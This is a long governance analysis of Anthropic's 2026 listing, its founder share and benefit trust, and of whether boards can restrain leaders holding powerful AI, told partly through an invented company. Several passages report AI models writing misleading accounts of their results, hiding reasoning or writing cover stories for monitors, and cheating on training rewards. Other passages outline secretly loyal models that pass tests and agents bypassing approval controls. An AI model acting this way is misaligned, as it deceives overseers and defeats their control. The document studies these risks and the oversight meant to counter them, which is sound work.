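Anthropic sold Class A stock to the public in November. On November 17 it planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later Anthropic (2026) raised the offering to 980 million shares and the price to $83. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had used their full option to buy another 147 million shares. The sale raised about $93.5 billion, more than SpaceX had raised in June.

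Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale. Public buyers paid more than Anthropic had expected, even though it had warned in its filing that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome of any shareholder vote.

### The founders' 50.1 percent

The Class F share keeps 50.1 percent of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues and however few the founders own. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders had about 240 million Class A shares when the company filed, so together they owned roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would leave the founders with about 2 percent of the stock and a fraction of the general vote about 25 times as large. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's fraction of the vote is 4.5 times his fraction of the stock.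 A founder could give away 98 percent and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. If all seven did so, together they would own about 0.2 percent of the company.

Bebchuk and Kastiel's warning about controllers with small stakes therefore applies strongly here. But founders with less money at stake would also lose less by holding back a profitable model.

A majority of the founders, currently four of the seven, decides how Class F votes. If they can't reach a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as Class A. For example, if Class A holders vote 70 to 30 for a proposal, Class F also splits 70 to 30 and the proposal passes. In a deadlock, the founders' ordinary shares would count like anyone else's. So would the shares held by two charities, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*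 (Rijo, 2026).

Class F ends if the founders' company goes 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders as members. Until then, each departure leaves control with fewer people. If only three founders remained, any two of them could direct 50.1 percent of the general vote. Those two could be Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board.

When Class F ends, Class A holders will have the whole general vote. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Outside shareholders will then have real votes for the first time, but they will need up to three annual meetings to replace the directors they elect.

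### Who chooses the trustees?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan for the trust to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search, so the company picked the people who were meant to restrain it. Trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is the only one of the original five still serving. Paul Christiano, another of the five, left in 2024 for a government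 job and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the fields trustees are meant to have expertise in, but none of the four became known for work in that field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

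The trustees are entitled to advance notice of certain major actions. Under the charter that applied before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to loops. The rule on models would cover handing one to another company, but it might not cover an ordinary release, in which customers use a model that stays on servers Anthropic controls.

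Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing, published four days later, states that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible if the trust blocks decisions through its four directors, who can outvote the other three if they all agree.

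### The seat that employees can decide

One of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. This comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article based on a TechCrunch report. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, also says one of the four seats needs an extra approval. Employees presumably vote through their Class E stock, since it has no other obvious use.

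This is probably what Mowshowitz means when he says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders have enough votes to fill three seats, the trust can fill another three without anyone's approval, and the employees may decide the seventh. The employees appear able only to accept or reject the trust's decisions, so they could keep a director in place or turn down a newcomer but could not install their own candidate.

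The trust elects most of Anthropic's board, which makes Anthropic a controlled company and exempts it from Nasdaq's usual rule that independent directors handle nominations. That exemption lets Daniela Amodei, a founder, sit on the nominating committee, where she can help challenge the trust's choices.

### Can shareholders change or abolish the trust?

The charter in force just before the listing gave other shareholders no way to override the trust. As loops explains, converting the trust's stock into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders.

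The trust also has its own governing agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described the arrangement as an experiment that might need correcting, and said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Press reports before the October filing put the necessary majority at 85 percent of the voting power.

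The founders' new Class F share would change who can meet that threshold, if the threshold still applies and Class F counts toward it. The founders would start with 50.1 percent of the vote and could abolish the trust by winning another 34.9 percent, which is 70 percent of the Class A votes. The other shareholders together would have only 49.9 percent, so they could not abolish it without the founders. If Class F does not count, the decision would depend mainly on outside investors.

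Those who can enforce the trust's agreement include Anthropic and groups of shareholders that have held enough stock for long enough, according to AI Lab Watch. The blog first feared that this was a loophole, then heard from an outsider that such terms are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the trust's rules. The company and its investors still hold the power to enforce the agreement, although the trust is supposed to protect everyone else.

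Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't share its mission obtains the trust's stock. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions, but these offer limited protection because they are hard to enforce.

### If the founders want to release a model

When every board seat is filled, Anthropic's four trust-elected directors can block the release of a model by four votes to three if they all consider it too dangerous. The founders can't order the release by a shareholder vote, and they can't remove those directors, because Class F shares carry no vote on their seats. Outside directors at Meta and SpaceX have no comparable protection.

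The trust's majority is only one seat, though, and one of its seats was still empty in late October, which left three trust-elected directors and three others. Before the listing, the charter let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If Anthropic kept that rule, Dario Amodei could settle a tied vote in favor of the release. Even on a full board, the managers would win if one trust-elected director sided with them. The trustees could later replace that director, but the model might already have been released.

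Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than OpenAI's to approve a risky release, because they have to weigh shareholders' profits even in decisions about safety.

The directors can object to a danger only if they hear about it. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Both hold trust seats, so warnings should reach people the founders didn't elect. But they have other careers and, like the members of OpenAI's committee, depend on the company's staff for most of the evidence.

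### If the trust wants a new chief executive

The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They would first have to persuade their four directors. If the directors refused, the trust could replace three of them at will, but removing the designated director without alleging misconduct might lead to an employee vote.

If Anthropic's employees sided with Amodei, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman in 2023, the designated director would stay and the trust would have only three certain votes out of seven. The employees could protect their chief executive by voting. If the vote failed, they could still threaten to resign, which OpenAI's employees had to do to get their way.

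The vote could also help the trust. If Anthropic's employees approved the trust's choice of director, the trustees would enter a dispute with the chief executive with public proof of staff support, which OpenAI's directors lacked. A campaign for those votes would force both sides to explain themselves, but the trustees would lose the secrecy that OpenAI's directors thought they needed.

If Amodei were dismissed, he could keep a good deal of power. The founders' votes could return him to the board, and he would still help decide how Class F votes. His successor would then have to run the company with Amodei as a director and the founders still holding Class F.

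### If an outsider makes a bid

A bidder could buy every Class A and Class N share, and so own all of Anthropic's economic value, without being able to elect any directors. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, but all the Class A shares together never have more than 49.9 percent of the general vote while Class F exists. A merger would also need the board's approval. The bidder would therefore have to win over both the founders and at least one of the trust's directors.

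A takeover would become somewhat easier after Class F ended. A buyer with most of the Class A stock could win three seats over three annual meetings, but the trust would still choose the other four directors, so the buyer would also have to remove the trust to control the board. If an 85 percent majority of shareholders could still remove it, a buyer with that share of the votes would not need the trustees' agreement.

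Even then, staggered terms would give the company some protection, because a buyer would need two annual meetings to win four of the seven seats. Most large American companies have given up staggered boards because such boards make directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic has more reason than most to want one, since it has long warned about powerful AI falling into the hands of authoritarian governments or criminals.

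### Why Anthropic wants both, and what critics say

Anthropic's filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company wants the trust, by contrast, to focus on extreme events and long-term issues. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic gave the example of ensuring that its leaders have incentives to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against foreign governments, rather than to make reaching the market first their top priority. It did not expect the trust to get involved in ordinary commercial strategy.

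That division is hard to maintain at an AI company. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its AI help build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals otherwise. That plan may be both the most important part of its commercial strategy and the most dangerous thing it does. Trustees who stayed out of the strategy would leave a decision about catastrophic risk to the founders and the board.

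Critics disagree about who has too much power. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported a warning from Harvard Law in June, before the terms of the listing were public. The founders' share largely removes the risk of an investor veto while it lasts, because public investors can't outvote united founders. But it also makes the mission depend heavily on those founders. Stokel-Walker asks who would get to say no if commercial pressure and safety conflicted.

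*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, a 2020 article by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, argues that corporate leaders have little incentive to protect outsiders beyond what also benefits shareholders. On a *Lawfare Daily* podcast about Anthropic's filing (Frazier 2026), Tallarita and Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, discussed what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. Anthropic tries to address this by letting trustees who don't profit from its stock choose most of its directors. This removes one of the incentives that Bebchuk and Tallarita described, but only for the trustees, because the directors still have duties to shareholders.

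Other critics want to see the trust's rules. The Wall Street Journal called the trust opaque a few days before the filing, and loops asked Anthropic to publish both the trust's agreement and a voting agreement the trust had apparently signed. The voting agreement might require the trust to choose directors in particular ways. Without these documents, outsiders can't tell whether the trustees are free to use the power the charter gives them.

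### What the trust has done

The trust's known actions are all appointments to the board. It appointed Narasimhan in April 2026 and also elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. It almost certainly chose Liddell too, though the announcement of his appointment did not mention the trust. It had earlier chosen Jay Kreps, a software executive, who served for two years. All four built their careers in business, which fits Mowshowitz's description of the trust as a governance body.

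There is no public sign that the trust has ever removed a director or that its directors have outvoted the founders. That could mean that the founders have acted responsibly, that the directors raised their objections in private, or that they had none.

The trust has been slow to use even its power to appoint directors. AI Lab Watch complained that the trust had not filled an earlier vacancy, left by Luke Muehlhauser. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty five months later, when Anthropic filed to go public. Meanwhile, the trustees filled places on the trust itself, adding Bernanke in June and Stubbs in October. At the time of the filing, the trust had three directors on a board of six, and filling the empty seat would have given it a majority.

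## Could any board restrain leaders who control a decisive technology?

Anthropic's trust-elected directors can outvote its founders, and OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release. Both arrangements assume that a vote in the boardroom changes what happens in the data center. For that to be true of any order a board gives, five things must hold:

1. The board knows what the company is doing.
2. It has the legal authority to give the order.
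3. Staff and computer systems carry the order out.
4. The board can replace a leader who refuses.
5. Courts and the government support the board against that leader.

A decisive technology is one that would let its holder overpower or do without the people who could normally refuse, replace or punish them. Nobody has shown that any AI model can do this yet, but AI could weaken all five conditions well before one can.

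Suppose Tarn, the invented AI developer, now has a chief executive called Lund, who is one of its five directors and has no extra votes. Lund is using Tarn's strongest model, which Tarn has not released, to design and train a successor. Three other directors want to pause this until outside experts have examined the model. They start from a better position than SpaceX's directors, who cannot dismiss Elon Musk.

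### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the best-known case that directors would fail to restrain leaders who control a decisive technology, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. They note that nobody can seize or hold power alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse. They argue that AI that could do their jobs would remove this check, so a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

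A head of state or military leader could replace people with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. The leader of an AI company could instead train a model to be secretly loyal, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves the leader when an opportunity comes. If that model helped to train later models, it could pass the loyalty on, and the armed forces might eventually buy robots that had it.

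The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few people at an AI company or in government could keep the strongest model for themselves and use its skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to gain power step by step. If AI were also doing the company's AI research, the company might pull far ahead of its rivals while outsiders still saw only its older models.

The argument is about the seizure of a country, but the same reasoning applies to a company, whose board also depends on people who can refuse an improper order. It concerns AI that is broadly more capable than people, so it is a forecast of what such systems would make possible, not a description of today's companies.

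### What would the board know?

When a company uses a model only internally, directors hear about it mainly from managers, because customers, rivals and outside researchers can't examine it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, warned that developers would use their most advanced systems internally first and that this use appeared to be ungoverned. Its main concerns were that a model with harmful goals of its own might corrupt the AI research it was helping with, and that a company's leaders might gather power without anyone outside noticing.

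*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

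Keeping a model for internal use only would protect the public from customers who misuse it. But it would remove the release decision, the only point at which OpenAI's safety committee is known to have used its power.

Tarn's directors would depend on Lund's reports, and small differences in wording can matter a lot. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company considered it plausible in the private version that the pace had more than doubled. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.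 Days later, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, because of what it expected from future models.

Even a director who read every internal document might not know whether Anthropic had crossed a danger threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the internal evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure about it. There is no sign that Anthropic misled its board, and few companies have let outsiders see so much.

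AI may also come to write more of what directors read. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that two models tested on a research task wrote misleading accounts of their results, so people had to check everything. Mills's sources said some advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Tarn's directors would need experts to check AI-written reports, and most people qualified to do so work for Lund.

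### Authority that arrives too late

Suppose an engineer warns one of Tarn's directors about the successor. The board has the legal authority to stop the project, because Delaware law puts it in charge of the whole business, including research.

A narrower protection, such as an investor's veto over releases, could fail because Lund could keep the model inside Tarn and sell the software or drug designs it produced. Some of the people Mills spoke to favor a version of this, in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and provide customers with products built with them.

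Time is a bigger problem for the board. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for public models. In the three months between quarterly board meetings, it would therefore grow by a factor of

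2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8

A board that approved a research plan for a model capable of 27-hour tasks would be overseeing one capable of 48-hour tasks by its next meeting. The board can meet sooner, but acting without a meeting normally requires the written consent of every director, including Lund. If AI made research ten times faster, a two-week wait for a special meeting would allow as much progress as nearly five months does today.

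### Who carries out the order?

Tarn's directors hold an emergency meeting and vote three to two to stop the project. Lund tells them it has stopped, but continues it under another name.

If the project needs 200 engineers, Lund probably can't hide it. Suppose each engineer has a 2 percent chance of reporting the deception, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 98 percent. If AI agents do most of the work and Lund needs only five engineers, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Real employees influence one another, so the exact numbers would differ, but replacing employees with AI leaves fewer people who might refuse or talk.

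AI already does much of this work. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher can produce. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and others at METR disagree with the calculation.

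Automation could help a board too. OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, a threat that would have been much weaker if AI could have done their jobs. At Tarn, the outcome would depend on whose instructions the agents accept. If Lund alone controls the accounts that direct the agents, they will carry on with the project. If the directors can transfer those accounts to someone else, they can keep Tarn running even if its staff walk out in support of Lund.

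The agents might also refuse to deceive the board. A developer can train models to reject illegal orders, and an agent has no salary to lose. But Lund's staff do the training, and it might not work reliably. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. According to Mills's sources, the strongest internal models have been difficult or even impossible to control in tests.

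### Replacing Lund

The directors discover the deception and dismiss Lund. Their new chief executive, Ames, takes over a company in which AI agents write the code, run the experiments and guard the network. If Lund has given those agents a hidden loyalty, Ames might not control the company. The agents could send Ames false reports or leave Lund a way back into the system, and Ames would probably rely on some of the same models to look for the problem.

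Exclusive access could also help Lund before the vote. Lund could use Tarn's strongest model to plan a campaign, prepare for a lawsuit and work out which director is most likely to give way, while the directors use the weaker models that everyone can buy.

A shortage of money has forced out leaders whom a board could not easily remove, as at Uber and WeWork. Suppose Tarn spends $50 billion a year and earns $20 billion. Investors supply the other $30 billion, and they can refuse to continue until Lund leaves. If the new model raises Tarn's income to $60 billion, Lund no longer needs their money.

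### Courts and the government

Lund refuses to accept the dismissal. Tarn's directors can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to rule on who holds the office, which it can do much faster than courts decide ordinary lawsuits. The ruling would have force because others would act on it. Banks would take payment instructions only from Ames, the cloud supplier would change the passwords, and the police could remove Lund from the building.

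Lund could try to win over the government first, for example by offering it sole use of a model that finds weaknesses in foreign computer networks. Even honest officials might accept, either because they believe a pause at Tarn would help a hostile country or because they already rely on Tarn's systems. The American government already relies on SpaceX's rockets in a similar way.

In the extreme case that Davidson and his co-authors describe, the police and the army would depend on systems loyal to Lund. The court could still rule for the directors, but nobody could enforce its decision.

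### Why a leader might still lose

This story depends on Lund having a good deal of luck: a model far better than anyone else's, enough time to use it, and outsiders who do nothing in the meantime.

The leading AI companies appear to be close in capability. In November 2026, models from the rivals Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). If Lund defied a court, the government could turn to Tarn's competitors for models nearly as good. At the rate of improvement METR reports, a company with a two-month lead would have models that could complete tasks about one and a half times as long as its rivals' models could, which is useful in business but hardly enough to overpower a state.

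Lund also needs data centers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies run their models with around 10,000 times as much computing power as the public can use. This supports the worry about exclusive access, but the advantage is hard to move, because someone who fled with a copy of the model weights would leave nearly all the computing power behind. Data centers are in known locations, and a government can cut off their electricity. Suppliers also have leverage over them through contracts.

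Developers also still need to raise money. Anthropic's public offering in November raised about a tenth of what the company had promised to spend, and a chief executive openly fighting a court would struggle to raise the rest. Courts can freeze bank accounts and put someone else in charge of a company's property, and governments can seize that property.

Hidden loyalties are also risky for the leader. Lund could not safely test beforehand whether the agents would hand over power, and a model trained to deceive everyone else might also deceive Lund.

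Founders may also be safer holders of this technology than investors or governments. Suppose investors elect a new board at Tarn that orders the release of a dangerous model to raise profits, and Lund refuses. Any mechanism that makes the board's orders effective would then help force the release. Financial markets reward speed, and a government that took the model might use it for war or to surveil its own citizens. A founder who has thought about the dangers for years, and whom nobody can dismiss, could leave the model switched off.

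That is a good argument for trusting some founders, but it provides no way to deal with one who turns out to be reckless, or with an heir. It also does not answer Davidson and his co-authors, who worry about what happens when nobody can stop the person in charge, however careful that person seemed at first. The other objections address their argument more directly and depend partly on facts that researchers have begun to measure.

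### How much research can AI do alone?

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data on models, computing and staffing, reading employee surveys and interviewing about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the increase to help from AI. On those figures, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research from speeding up further over the next year.

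The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Well-defined tasks also favor AI, because it can check its own answers. But METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, so its full case may be stronger than the published one.

In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent a training method without human help. Owen and Bye gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to beat a strong existing method. They compared the results with those of a recent human-devised technique that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

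GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Two newer models whose training data probably included the human technique did better but still fell short of it.

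Two other tests had similar outcomes. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents completed all the engineering for two unpublished research projects without help, but the original researchers rejected the results. Hong found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

These findings are compatible with METR's. AI can double the pace of research by doing the engineering while people choose the questions and judge the answers. Lund then still needs those people, and they could stop the successor by refusing to work on it.

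The results may not hold for long, or for the strongest models. Owen and Bye's two main models were no longer the latest when they published, and a company could use far more computing power than they did. Internal models have also done excellent original work, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, by an unreleased version of Claude. Mathematicians can check a proof, though, while the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear.

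Forecasts of how much AI research will be automated in 2027 differ widely. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude could be leading the company's research by the middle of the year and doing nearly all of it by the end. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google lists its Gemini 4 Argon model as below both of Google's thresholds for automated AI research, and estimates about a 30 percent chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027.

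### Will the leader's advantage grow?

Faster research does not necessarily give one company a larger lead. Measure progress in months at the old pace, and suppose Tarn starts *L* months ahead of its closest rival. If Tarn now works at *a* times the old pace and the rival at *b* times, then after *t* months Tarn's lead is

*L* + (*a* − *b*)*t*

If Tarn leads a rival by three months and both companies double their pace, the lead remains three months of old-pace progress, which the rival can now make in six weeks. If the rival reaches only 1.5 times the old pace, Tarn's lead grows to nine months of old-pace progress within a year. The argument made by Davidson and his co-authors therefore depends on one company accelerating more than the others, either because its models are better at research or because it keeps them to itself.

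METR studied only Anthropic in this depth, so its assessment cannot settle whether Anthropic has accelerated more than its rivals. Its estimate fell from 2 to 1.4 when it included other companies' models, which could mean that Anthropic has accelerated more or that the estimate is sensitive to which models are counted. Public rankings don't settle the question either, because, as Mowshowitz points out, the recent acceleration shows clearly only when the data include unreleased models. But OpenAI's unreleased models have helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems, so Anthropic is not the only company with much stronger models that it has not released.

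### What would show who is right?

For now, Tarn's directors would probably win if they knew about the project and had a few months to fight, because Lund would still need engineers, chips and investors, and the government would have other suppliers. Of these conditions, the directors' knowledge is the one AI has already weakened most.

| Question | Would suggest that leaders are escaping control | Would suggest that boards can still restrain them |
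|---|---|---|
| Does the leader need staff? | AI invents training methods as good as the best human ones and a handful of people can run the research | Projects still stall when senior researchers leave or refuse |
| Does one company pull ahead? | Its internal models stay a year or more ahead of every rival's | Rivals match each breakthrough within a few months |
| Does the leader need investors? | Income from AI pays for all the company's chips and power | The company keeps having to raise money |
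| Can anyone find a hidden loyalty? | Testers miss loyalties that other researchers planted on purpose | Testers find them reliably, even in the strongest models |
| Does the state support the board? | A government protects a leader who defies a board or court | A leader obeys an order that costs the company a great deal |

Outsiders can track a company's finances through its published accounts, and a clash with a court would be hard to hide. But they can judge how much the company needs its staff, or how far ahead its best model is, only if the company gives someone access and lets them publish their findings.

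## Which changes would make a board's decision stick?

Tarn's chief executive, Lund, had no extra votes, so new voting rules would not have helped the directors stop the secret project. They needed to hear about it sooner and to control the computers it ran on. For a director who opposes the founder at Meta or SpaceX, the first obstacle is the founder's votes. Most reform proposals deal with only one of these problems.

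### Votes and board seats

The Council of Institutional Investors asked SpaceX for a sunset clause that would end its founder's extra votes within seven years, unless each class of shareholders voted to extend them. In 2018, the Council asked the New York Stock Exchange to make such a clause a condition of listing (Bertsch, Borrus and colleagues, *Petition to NYSE on Multiclass Sunset Provisions*), and Nasdaq received a similar petition. The Council's *Letter to Delaware State Bar Association* (2019) proposed putting the limit into Delaware law. SpaceX and Anthropic still listed in 2026 without a time limit.

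Other clauses end the extra votes when the founder's stake falls below a minimum, or when the founder dies or becomes incapacitated. *Sunrise, Sunset* (Winden 2018) lists companies with both the death and incapacity triggers, which keep control from passing to heirs. A minimum stake of 10 percent would leave Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk in control today, but it would remove Anthropic's founders from control once they gave away the shares they have pledged, which would penalize them for giving.

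Seven years is also a long time in AI, and a clause that started when SpaceX and Anthropic listed would not take effect until 2033. The Council's petition covered only future listings, so it would not have applied to Meta or Alphabet. The best objection is that a board that answers to outside shareholders might be less cautious than the founder. Most outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet voted against the AI oversight proposals in 2026.

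Italy already has a version of Bebchuk and Hamdani's proposal for directors elected by outside shareholders. A 2005 law requires its listed companies to reserve at least one board seat for minority shareholders' candidates. Such a director can read the board papers, demand an expert and record an objection without fearing that the founder will vote them out. But the other directors can still settle the matter before the meeting.

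The smallest change would be to publish vote counts for each class of shares. Outside shareholders at Meta now have to estimate how many of their own votes supported a proposal by subtracting Zuckerberg's. Shareholders proposed separate counts there in 2025, and he had enough votes to defeat the proposal. Publishing the counts would cost almost nothing and make opposition harder to play down, but it would not require the board to act.

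### Getting bad news to directors

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a team inside the company that checks its risk management and reports to the board instead of to senior managers. At Tarn, the engineers would manage the risks of the models they build, a safety team would advise and challenge them, and the auditors would check whether both were doing their jobs. Most listed companies already divide the work this way, and Schuett thinks AI developers should copy them before inventing anything new.

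Lund continued the project under another name, which an auditor might well have discovered by comparing the computing Tarn paid for with the projects its board had approved. Studies of ordinary companies link internal audit to better fraud prevention, though auditors there have a clearer idea of what to look for.

Schuett concedes that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the value of an audit depends on whether the auditors can recognize a bad practice. Capture seems the most serious problem. If Lund sets the chief auditor's pay, reporting to the board won't do much to keep the auditor independent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses how a company choosing between its own staff and outsiders must balance the auditors' independence against the security of its secrets.

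Evaluators from another organization can be more independent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving them lasting, employee-like access to every leading AI company. He cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic has since begun working with some outside evaluators.

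To help a board directly, these evaluators would need to be able to meet directors without managers present. They would also need protection from the company they examine. Anthropic kept METR from publishing much of its most informative evidence, and a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can later ask them to leave. A legal right of access would at least prevent the company from removing them.

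Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to let certain staff report a catastrophic danger anonymously within the company. The company must give the person who reported it monthly updates on its investigation, and must share the reports and responses with its directors and officers at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with a director or officer accused in it. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but counts the secure channel as a step forward.

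But the anonymous channel covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. An ordinary engineer on Lund's project might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Three months is also a long wait if the danger is urgent, though the company can tell its directors sooner.

### Who can use or copy the model?

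Information does not help the board if Lund can ignore its order. A company can program its systems to require several people's approval before anyone copies the model weights, starts a large training run or changes who directs the AI agents. Anthropic announced in 2025 that access to its weights would need two people's authorization. Armed forces use the same principle for nuclear weapons.

Suppose Tarn gives approval rights to up to five people. Each has a 20 percent chance of approving an improper request because Lund makes it, and a 20 percent chance of refusing a proper one. The results below assume they decide independently.

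| Approvals needed | Improper request succeeds | Proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person, who decides alone | 20% | 20% |
| Three of five | 6% | 6% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring three of five improves both results. Requiring all five makes abuse very unlikely but lets any one person paralyze the company.

The calculation fails if Lund appoints all five, because they will then tend to agree with Lund. The board would have to choose at least three of them and keep Lund from dismissing them. Whoever maintains the approval system, including an AI agent, might be able to bypass it. Even so, this is the only change inside the company that would physically stop Lund from using the model without anyone first having to persuade a court or investor to act.

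### What the state laws require

California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template. Large developers, with revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
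|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The laws place most of these duties on the company and let it decide what its directors do. The California framework must describe the company's internal governance, how it handles risks from models it uses only internally, and how it protects unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders. The company must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use.

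California also requires a company to comply with its own framework, which gives a board a way to strengthen its authority. If Tarn's framework said that no model could help build its successor without the directors' approval, Lund would break state law by going ahead, and the attorney general could sue. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Tarn spends in under 11 minutes. Lund could also change the framework, if the board let him, and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

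The definition of a serious incident leaves another gap, because unauthorized copying of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury. Lund could take a copy, and unless something else triggered a report, nobody would have to tell the state until someone was hurt.

The law firm Akerman argues that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois tries to fix this by requiring audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audits as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

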